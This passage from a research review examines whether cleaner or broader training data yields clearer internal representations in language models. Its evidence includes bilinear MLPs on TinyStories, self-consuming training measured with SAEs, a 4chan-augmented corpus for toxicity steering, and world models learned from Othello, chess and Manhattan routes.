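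Finke and colleagues compared two models, one trained on each corpus, to see whether the more varied text changed a model's internals. Each model had a single layer and 8 million parameters. Both used bilinear MLPs, because a researcher can work out what such a layer does from its weights alone.

An ordinary MLP doesn't allow this. Suppose a neuron calculates ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising x₁ from 0 to 0.8 raises the result by 0.8 if x₂ is 1, but has no effect if x₂ is 0. Because the effect of one input depends on the others, the researcher has to run the model on many examples to learn what the neuron usually does.

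A bilinear neuron instead multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. With two inputs, it might calculate

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

The three numbers on the right, 3, 5 and −2, describe the neuron completely. The 5 is the contribution of the two inputs together, and it is the same whatever text the model is reading. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to combine these numbers across all the neurons in a layer. For any output, the result is a table with one entry for each pair of inputs:

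output = sum over all i and j of Bᵢⱼ · xᵢ · xⱼ

They also found that language models with the simpler bilinear layers reached the same loss as models with more common layers when trained for the same time, and did only slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data.

In a single-layer model, the inputs correspond to tokens in the text and the outputs to possible next tokens. An entry might show that "three" and "little" together make "pigs" more likely. Finke and colleagues simplified further by leaving out the attention heads, so the prediction depends only on the current token. This gives one number for each pair of current and next tokens, about 10 million in all. Most were small, and the researchers sorted the 10,000 largest into types.

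In both models, many of the largest entries linked the pieces of a split word, such as "decor" and "ations". But the TinyStories model also had many strong links between whole words. Its largest entry linked the start of a story to "once", and the link from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th. In the SimpleStories model, links between whole words were spread more evenly through the list, and few were near the top.

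Stray characters made up roughly 6–10% of the largest entries in the TinyStories model. One strong entry linked "œ" to the letter "g", and another linked "€" to a quotation mark. Finke and colleagues suspect an encoding error. These characters typically appear when software decodes curly quotation marks wrongly. Such errors produce the same few characters in the same places every time, which would explain why a model could learn them so well.

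This result bears on the argument that noise takes up capacity in a model. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, junk biographies slowed learning, but the model retained almost nothing from them because there were far too many to learn. The stray characters in TinyStories did leave traces in the model, probably because they were so regular. Developers who want to keep unwanted features out of a model may therefore need to worry more about small, systematic faults in the data than about random ones. However, the 6–10% is a share of the largest entries, not of the whole model. An entry for "œ" also matters only when "œ" appears, unless it interferes with something else in the model, which Finke and colleagues did not measure.

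This comparison shows that repetition and faults in a corpus can leave traces in a model's weights. It doesn't establish Finke and colleagues' claim that SimpleStories improves interpretability, because it doesn't show that the TinyStories model was harder to understand. A strong link from "once" to "upon" correctly reflects the text and is one of the easiest things to interpret in any language model. The comparison also leaves out the attention heads, where a model combines information from different words, and covers only one model per corpus. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good substitute for researchers' own judgement of how easy a model is to work with.

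Both corpora are synthetic, so the comparison tests variety and cleanliness, not whether a person or a model wrote the text. Pearce and colleagues also found a case where adding noise made the weights clearer. When they trained bilinear image classifiers on ordinary pictures of handwritten digits, the models put weight on a few irrelevant pixels near the edges. After they added random noise to the training pictures, the main patterns in the weights looked more like digits, and fewer patterns mattered. The noise probably made single pixels less useful for classification. Random noise in an image is very different from garbled text, but the result shows that clean inputs can let a model learn accidental details.

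SimpleStories may be more useful to interpretability researchers for its labels. Every story is labeled with the theme, topic, style and narrative feature from its prompt, so researchers can train probes to detect them. Finke and colleagues did this for models with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters. In all but the smallest, probes identified the labels better than GPT-4o-mini did by reading the stories. When the researchers replaced the 35-million-parameter model's weights with random numbers, the probes kept only about 40% of their accuracy, so the model had learned much of what the probes detected. TinyStories has no such labels, and there is no comparable result for a model trained on it.

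The labels are imperfect because the stories GPT-4o-mini wrote did not always clearly reflect the prompt. Given a finished story and the list of options, GPT-4o-mini identified the topic 49% of the time but the style only 14.5%.

### Training on a model's own output

The best-known worry about synthetic text is model collapse, in which models trained on model-written text gradually lose rare content. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and makes a new die whose odds match those ten rolls. The new die can never produce a 2, and neither can any later die based on its rolls. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one number 73% of the time. A language model is most likely to lose rare words and facts in this way. Real training may be less fragile. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that,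 according to later analyses, the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions.

Most research on collapse has measured what models write. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) examined what happens inside them. The experiment started with two already trained models, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each model generated about 5.1 million tokens of text and then trained on it. The updated model generated the next batch, and the process continued for five generations.

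As a control, the researchers trained a second copy of each model for the same number of steps on new passages from the Pile. Without this control, any change could have come from the extra training alone. Each reported result is the difference between the two copies at the same generation.

The models trained on their own output became worse at predicting ordinary text. Gupte and colleagues measured this by perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. By the fifth generation, perplexity was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Pythia's control also got worse, from 23.2 to about 30, so extra training did some damage even with human text. The test passages came from the Pile, as did the control's training text, so the control's familiarity with that kind of text may explain part of both gaps.

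To study the models' internals, the researchers used SAEs trained on the original models. They first applied each SAE unchanged to later generations, then trained it further on each new model's hidden states.

| | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity at generation 5, relative to the control | 2.13 | 1.46 |
| Fit of the unchanged SAE | worse with each generation | almost the same at layer 5, somewhat worse at layer 12, much worse at layer 19 |
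| Fit after refitting | mostly recovered | almost fully recovered |
| Probes using one to five SAE items, after refitting | still worse than the control | mostly recovered |

In Pythia, the unchanged SAEs needed more active items and still reconstructed the hidden states less accurately. This happened with three SAE designs and three dictionary sizes, and the decline was greatest with the largest dictionary. In Gemma, the effect depended on the layer's depth. Gupte and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that early layers mostly handle the form of words, which is similar in human and generated text, while later layers handle meaning, which may be less varied in generated text.

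The probe results are the most relevant to the question of clean structure. The researchers trained probes on 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a text's language or a person's profession. In Pythia, probes that could use only one, two or five items of the refitted SAE did worse than in the control, and those with one item did worst. Probes that could use every item did about as well as in the control, so the information was still there but had spread over more items.

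Refitting can therefore restore an SAE's accuracy without restoring its usefulness. Gupte and colleagues use the rotation argument about SAE dictionaries to explain how this is possible, though they don't claim that a rotation took place.

Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind. The team's other two benchmarks, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, gave mixed results in both models. Chanin advises against using either benchmark, so these results add little evidence.

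The difference between the two models is hard to interpret. Gemma is much larger, but it was also trained with a lower learning rate and with its weights stored at lower numerical precision, which can round very small updates to zero. It may have kept its structure because its weights changed less.

Even the Pythia result has other possible explanations. The researchers refitted the original SAE instead of training a new one, so it may have stayed too close to its original form. A new SAE might have found a single dictionary item for each of the same concepts. The model had also become much less capable, which alone could make its representations less clear. Gupte and colleagues compared the models only after equal amounts of training, not at equal loss.

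Each sequence of models also used only one training seed, so the error bars show how much the results vary when the SAE is refitted, but not how much they would vary if the five generations of training were repeated. The experiment started with Pythia models already trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of human text, and the five generations added only about 26 million. The results therefore concern how synthetic text disturbs an existing structure. A model trained on synthetic text from the beginning might develop a quite different one.

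### How textbook generation differs

The Phi team's method should be less harmful than this loop, partly because GPT-3.5 wrote the textbooks for phi-1, a far smaller model that could learn new things from them. Pythia and Gemma were trained on their own text, which could only reinforce their mistakes.

The Phi team also told the writing model what to write about and for whom. In the experiment by Gupte and colleagues, each passage began with only a start-of-text marker, and the model continued at random. To isolate the effect of self-training, the researchers kept everything the model wrote and mixed in no human text. They cite earlier research on reducing collapse by filtering the output or keeping human text in the mixture. Unlike theirs, Phi-2's corpus included filtered web pages.

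Using a stronger model to write the text and filtering its output does not remove every risk. Any model repeats certain topics and phrases, as Mia and her deep breaths show, and a filter that checks one passage at a time won't detect that a thousand good passages are nearly the same. Phi-1.5 may have had this problem. *It's All Training* (2026) argues that relying on a single format, the rewritten textbook, made Phi-1.5 vulnerable to losing variety in wording. Repetitive text could cause a model to merge features that should be separate, but the self-training experiment did not test for that.

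### A synthetic corpus against Wikipedia and educational PDFs

*It's All Training* also describes one of the most closely matched comparisons of synthetic and human-written text. The French company PleIAs and several universities built SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write training examples for two smaller models, which then generated the corpus. The first model wrote questions about each passage, varying their type, difficulty, style and intended reader. The second answered them using the source passage, which should limit invented facts. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that a model trained on SYNTH would not learn to answer everything confidently.

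The team trained three models, each with 600 million parameters and the same architecture, tokenizer and number of training steps. One learned from SYNTH, one from English Wikipedia, and one from FinePDFs-Edu, a collection of educational PDFs.

| Training text | Size of corpus | Passes through it | Multiple-choice score (22 tests) | Open-ended score (8 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | almost 80 billion tokens | about 2 | 42.2% | 24.3% |
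| English Wikipedia | about 9 billion | about 17 | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | about 130 billion | about 1.2 | 25.1% | 13.5% |

The two models trained on human text gave no valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the team fine-tuned them on conversations and practice exam questions. Both models still scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, so some of its advantage probably comes from practice with the format. The team argues that format can't be the whole explanation because the gap remained after fine-tuning. But brief fine-tuning may not make up for billions of tokens of practice, and a model's score may understate what it has learned if it can't handle the question format.

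Besides test scores, the team measured how many of a model's statements about a subject were correct, how often it declined to answer, and how two automatic classifiers rated the training text. They also looked at symbols that SYNTH models write in their reasoning to mark a step as certain or uncertain. In the largest model, an average of 50% of the statements in an answer were correct when the certainty symbols dominated, and 41% when the uncertainty symbols did. These symbols make the output more informative, but they don't show whether the model has a separate direction for uncertainty in its hidden states. The team reports no probes, SAEs or other measurements of hidden states.

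The SYNTH and Wikipedia models would be a good pair for such measurements. Their corpora share many facts, but SYNTH states them in many wordings, while the Wikipedia model was trained on the same articles about 17 times. If Allen-Zhu and Li's results carry over, a probe should extract a fact from the subject's name more easily in the SYNTH model. Training the Wikipedia model took about 940 hours of computing on H100 chips, so another group could reproduce it at moderate cost.

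A comparison of the SYNTH and Wikipedia models would have to use facts that appear equally often in both training runs. SYNTH contains about 100 questions for each source passage, and its model was trained on the corpus about twice, so many facts probably appeared far more often in its training than in the Wikipedia model's.

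## Experiments in which rougher or broader data gave clearer representations

Several controlled experiments go against the hypothesis. In one, adding posts from an abusive web forum to a clean corpus made toxicity easier to read from a language model's internals and easier to suppress. In others, small transformers learned board games or the streets of Manhattan, and some of those trained on random moves formed much clearer internal maps than those trained on expert games or efficient routes. The random moves all obeyed the rules, so these experiments test the effect of broader data, and only the forum experiment tests rougher data.

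### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues found that a tiny transformer stored rare sequences in more entangled directions, and they suspected that training on a filtered corpus likewise entangles a model's representation of toxicity. They trained OLMo-1B models on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. The proportion of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Every model got the same amount of C4, so adding 4chan text raised the total from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

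They then ran the models on 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a machine-written collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and used a linear probe on each attention head to distinguish the toxic statements from the harmless ones. The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none (p = 0.0002). The average gain was small (95% confidence interval: 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points), but the 4chan model also had more heads with very high accuracy. The p-value seems to come from comparing heads within two models, so it gives little indication of how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

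In another test, the researchers trained probes on the hidden states at each layer, took the direction from the most accurate layer, and listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors lay closest to it. About 6 of the 50 were toxic in the model trained without 4chan data, compared with 11 in the model trained with 25% 4chan data.

The largest differences appeared in steering. While each model generated text, the researchers shifted the outputs of 30 heads away from toxicity, at one of three strengths. An automatic rater scored the text from 0 to 100 for toxicity. Loss on ordinary web text shows how much the steering damaged the model's other abilities.

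| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 and 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 and 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 and 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
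| C4 and 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but it cut toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts by 33 points in the 4chan model and by only 5 in the clean one. A less entangled direction should have this effect. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model, compared with 0.28 in the clean one. The same nominal strength may push the two models by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare them at similar losses. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 4chan model with medium steering (toxicity 14.3, loss 2.85) did about as well as the clean model with strong steering (toxicity 13.3, loss 2.88). The 4chan model's advantage is therefore large on ToxiGen but depends on the steering strength on Real Toxicity Prompts.

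With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the proportion of 4chan data rose to 10%, then increased again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. The probe results come from the model with 25% 4chan data, which is more than was best for steering, so a concept can be easy for a probe to detect in a model that is not the easiest to steer.

The 10% model also responded better to other ways of reducing toxicity. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, its ToxiGen score was 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a much smaller gap, 37.6 against 39.3. Automatically generated prompts designed to elicit harmful answers worked 38.5% of the time on the strongly steered 10% model and 46% of the time on the strongly steered clean model.

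The models with more 4chan data also trained on more text, up to 28% more, and longer training could by itself improve a probe's accuracy. Longer training probably doesn't explain the steering results, because the 10% model was no better than the clean model at predicting ordinary web text, and steering became less effective past 10% even though the total amount of training text kept growing. Adding the same number of extra tokens from C4 would have been a better control.

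The experiment also covered only one concept, toxicity. It shows that a model represents toxicity better after training on a lot of toxic text, which fits the link between frequency and entanglement in the tiny transformer. It doesn't show whether the model's representations of other subjects, such as chemistry or French, became clearer too, and they may have become slightly worse. The main evidence from OLMo-1B also comes from probes, nearby words and steering, not the entanglement score.

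Using raw forum posts to get a clearer representation has a practical drawback for developers. Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic: its score on Real Toxicity Prompts rose from 31 to 46. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run it without the steering. The added toxicity doesn't weaken the finding about internal structure.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

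A corpus can cover harmful subjects without including raw abuse. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model saw only text that a filter had judged safe. For the others, they added material about harmful subjects from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. To make this material, a language model rewrote harmful pages to keep their information and explain the dangers, and turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.

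Linear probes on the last layer separated safe web pages from harmful ones slightly better when the rewritten material started earlier. The improvement was larger when the training text also included a special marker for harmful content, which is less surprising because those models had to learn when the marker was likely to appear. Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt harmfully.

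An earlier start also means more rewritten text, so these results don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. But they suggest that a curated corpus can gain some of the benefit Li and colleagues got from 4chan data, provided the curation rewrites difficult material instead of deleting it.

### Othello games by experts and by chance

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. A list of moves shows where each disc was placed but not its current colour, so a model given only the list has to infer the state of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one model on championship games and another on random legal games, then used probes to read the colour of the disc on each square from the hidden states.

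Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) later gave the same two models harder tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. If two openings lead to the same board, a model should allow the same moves after both. The compression score measures how often it does. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's move with a random legal one and checked whether the model could still finish the game without an illegal move.

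| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Games used for training | about 112,000 | 20 million |
| Top predictions that were illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest error of a linear probe | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Lowest error of a small neural-network probe | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Valid games with detours on 10% of moves | 5% | 97% |

The linear probes did poorly on both models, given that even a model with random parameters had an error of only 26.7%. The labels were the cause. Later researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that, with those labels, linear probes on the random-game model exceed 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer. The technique gave poor results on a model trained on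 human games, according to *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024).

The random-game model had about 180 times as many games to learn from, which could explain the whole difference. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of model on equal numbers of games. With 20,000 games, GPT-2 chose an illegal move 17.7% of the time after training on championship games and 26.8% after training on random ones. The other six kinds of model, when trained from scratch, also did better with championship games. GPT-2's error rate was still 10.4% after training on 2 million random games, compared with 5.6% after training on the full championship collection of roughly 120,000 games. It fell below 0.1% only with the full random collection.

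With the same number of training games, expert data reduced errors faster. But Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of game it had trained on. Expert games tend to follow familiar lines, so a model can often make a legal move by copying a popular reply, without representing the whole board. The detour test can detect this shortcut, but the models tested that way had trained on very different numbers of games. A fair comparison would train both models on equal numbers of games, test them on the same unusual positions, and measure how accurately probes can recover the board state from their activations.

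### Chess at several sizes

Karvonen suspected that the human-game Othello model had seen too few games. Far more chess games are available, so he trained a model on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in a model with random parameters. He also deleted a piece from the model's internal board by subtracting the direction for that piece from the hidden states. The share of its moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 40.5% to 92%, so the model was using its internal board to choose moves. Human data can produce a readable, linear representation if there is enough of it.

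In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) compared human, engine and random games as training data for one 86-million-parameter architecture. They trained linear probes to read the board and then had each model play against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A model failed if it made an illegal move or ended the game at the wrong time.

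| Training games | Squares read correctly | Games failed against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 95.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1% | 82.3% |
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 67.3% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 96.4% | 14.9% |
| 16 million human | 97.0% | 10.7% |

These results favour curated games, including in the one comparison with equal numbers. But each probe was again applied to the kind of games its model had trained on. The high-quality games were also shorter, averaging 75 moves against 97 for the random games, and the probes identified pieces less accurately as games went on.

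The human-game model's apparent reliability depended heavily on familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity built a stronger opponent that picks the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. It got the human-game model to make an illegal move just under 40% of the time when games began with openings from the training data, and 86% of the time when they began with 60 random moves.

The model trained on 10 million random games was no sounder, so the chess results don't show that random games are better. The same opponent succeeded against it 97% of the time even after familiar openings, although more than half of those failures were wrongly predicted endings. The results do show that a model trained on good games can appear to have learned the rules when part of what it has learned is only what usually happens.

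Balogh and Jelasity also question how much their models use the board the probes find. In one experiment, an opponent chose moves to confuse the probe reading the human-game model. About 81% of the illegal moves that followed were also illegal on the board the probe had read, so a wrong internal board could not explain them. Karvonen's edits did change his model's moves, but Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where a model may no longer need the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) now allows more systematic comparisons. It provides 10 million games for training models to track a board exactly, and a separate set of random games to test whether they can do so outside human play.

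### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The clearest evidence for using broader data comes from a study in which Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between pairs of Manhattan intersections. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that simulated varying traffic, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn.

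In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged these models' hidden states for each intersection to find the direction representing it, then tested how well those directions identified the taxi's position.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
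| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Turns for which a probe found the correct next intersection | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour | 35.9° | 38.0° | 48.1° |
| Valid routes with random detours on 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | at least 99% |

The random-walk model was cleaner on every internal measure in the table, including overlap. An angle of 36 degrees corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.81, and 48 degrees to 0.67. The directions also affected behaviour. Beckmann and colleagues edited the hidden state to move the taxi to a different intersection. At 94% of intersections, the random-walk model usually made the correct turn for the new position. The two models trained on efficient routes did so at 15% and 17%.

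Differences in model size and amount of data do not explain the results well. The model trained on routes with traffic had 17 times as many parameters as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and 14 times as many training tokens, but its internal map was little better. Beckmann and colleagues also report a random-walk model with 48 narrow layers. By a rough count, those layers have as many parameters as the shortest-route model's layers. The random-walk model identified 99.7% of intersections. Its hidden states have 384 dimensions, half as many as the shortest-route model's, yet its representations of intersections overlapped less, with an average angle of 47.1 degrees.

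Beckmann and colleagues also revised an earlier conclusion about the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues had judged its internal map incoherent because the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets. According to the newer analysis, the internal map is accurate, but the model sometimes misrepresents its current position. It represents 4,516 intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its hidden state. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can exceed it, so even this model, the cleanest of the three large ones, makes mistakes. Strengthening the correct direction after every turn raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

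### Cases that force a model to tell things apart

Expert and filtered data can leave out the cases that distinguish one property from another. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, and strong players choose only three of them. In random games, each legal move follows the position one time in 30, and illegal moves never do. In expert games, the other 27 legal moves and all the illegal ones have a frequency of about zero. A model trained to predict the next move in expert games can treat a blunder and an illegal move alike in that position with almost no increase in its prediction error. Balogh and Jelasity give this as the reason predicting moves from good games is a poor way to learn the rules.

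The taxi models fit the same explanation. Efficient routes use only some of the turns available at an intersection, so a model can predict them fairly well from the direction of the destination and memorized common roads. Beckmann and colleagues found that the models trained on efficient routes had a working internal representation of the direction to the destination but almost no usable map. Random walks take every turn from every intersection, and predicting which turns are possible requires the taxi's exact location.

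The random-walk model's mistakes also fit this explanation. They were concentrated late in long rides, when the taxi was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the model's training data but 5.4% of the test in which it made illegal moves.

A gap in the training data does not always do harm. In the Othello study, Li and colleagues removed every random game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. When a model trained on the rest was tested on games that began with the missing move, only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal. The remaining games included discs flipping in every direction and in many combinations, so the model could learn the rule from them. Whether the remaining examples separate the properties in question matters more than how much text a filter removes.

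Toxicity may work in a similar way. If a corpus mentions a minority group only in neutral articles, representing hostility separately from the group does little to help a model predict the text. Hostile posts about the same group make the distinction useful. But adding 4chan text also made toxicity more frequent, and frequency alone might explain the result. A researcher could test this by keeping the number of toxic passages fixed and varying whether they concern the same subjects as the neutral ones.

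Random games contain no player skill for a model to estimate, whereas Karvonen found that his chess model estimated how strong the players were. Probes on its hidden states distinguished weak players from strong ones 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a model with random parameters. The model's win rate against a chess engine fell from 69.6% to 16.7% when games began with 20 random moves. Adding the direction for high skill raised it to 43.2%, so the model had retained knowledge of good play. Karvonen suggests that the odd opening had led it to predict the moves of a weak player, and it seems to have learned that strange positions go with weak players.

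### If coverage counts as quality

A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that coverage is part of quality, so these experiments did compare good data with bad. The Phi team itself wanted "balanced" text, and a good chess textbook explains illegal moves and shows blunders, which a collection of championship games does not. On this view, random walks are the higher-quality data on Manhattan's streets because of their broader coverage.

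A classifier that scores pages one at a time cannot detect whether the corpus as a whole contains both sides of a contrast. For example, it may give high scores to calm articles about immigration and low scores to every angry post, so that filtering removes the examples that would help a model separate the subject from the tone. The phi-1 filter scored pages this way, so it could have had this effect even if it improved the model's test results.

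The broader definition also risks making the hypothesis impossible to refute, because any corpus that produces clear structure would count as high-quality. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure coverage before training. For example, they could count the passages that contain Python code or a friendly explanation but not both. The hypothesis would then predict that a model has more trouble separating the two when such passages are rare.

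A narrower claim still stands, which is that text in which two properties often vary separately should help a model represent them separately, given enough examples. This gives developers a reason to rewrite some low-quality text, as Sam and colleagues did, instead of discarding it. But broad data may take longer to help. With 20,000 Othello games or 500,000 chess games, the models trained on good play did better on games like those in their training data. A developer with a small training budget may therefore still do better with a narrow corpus if the model will mostly meet familiar cases.
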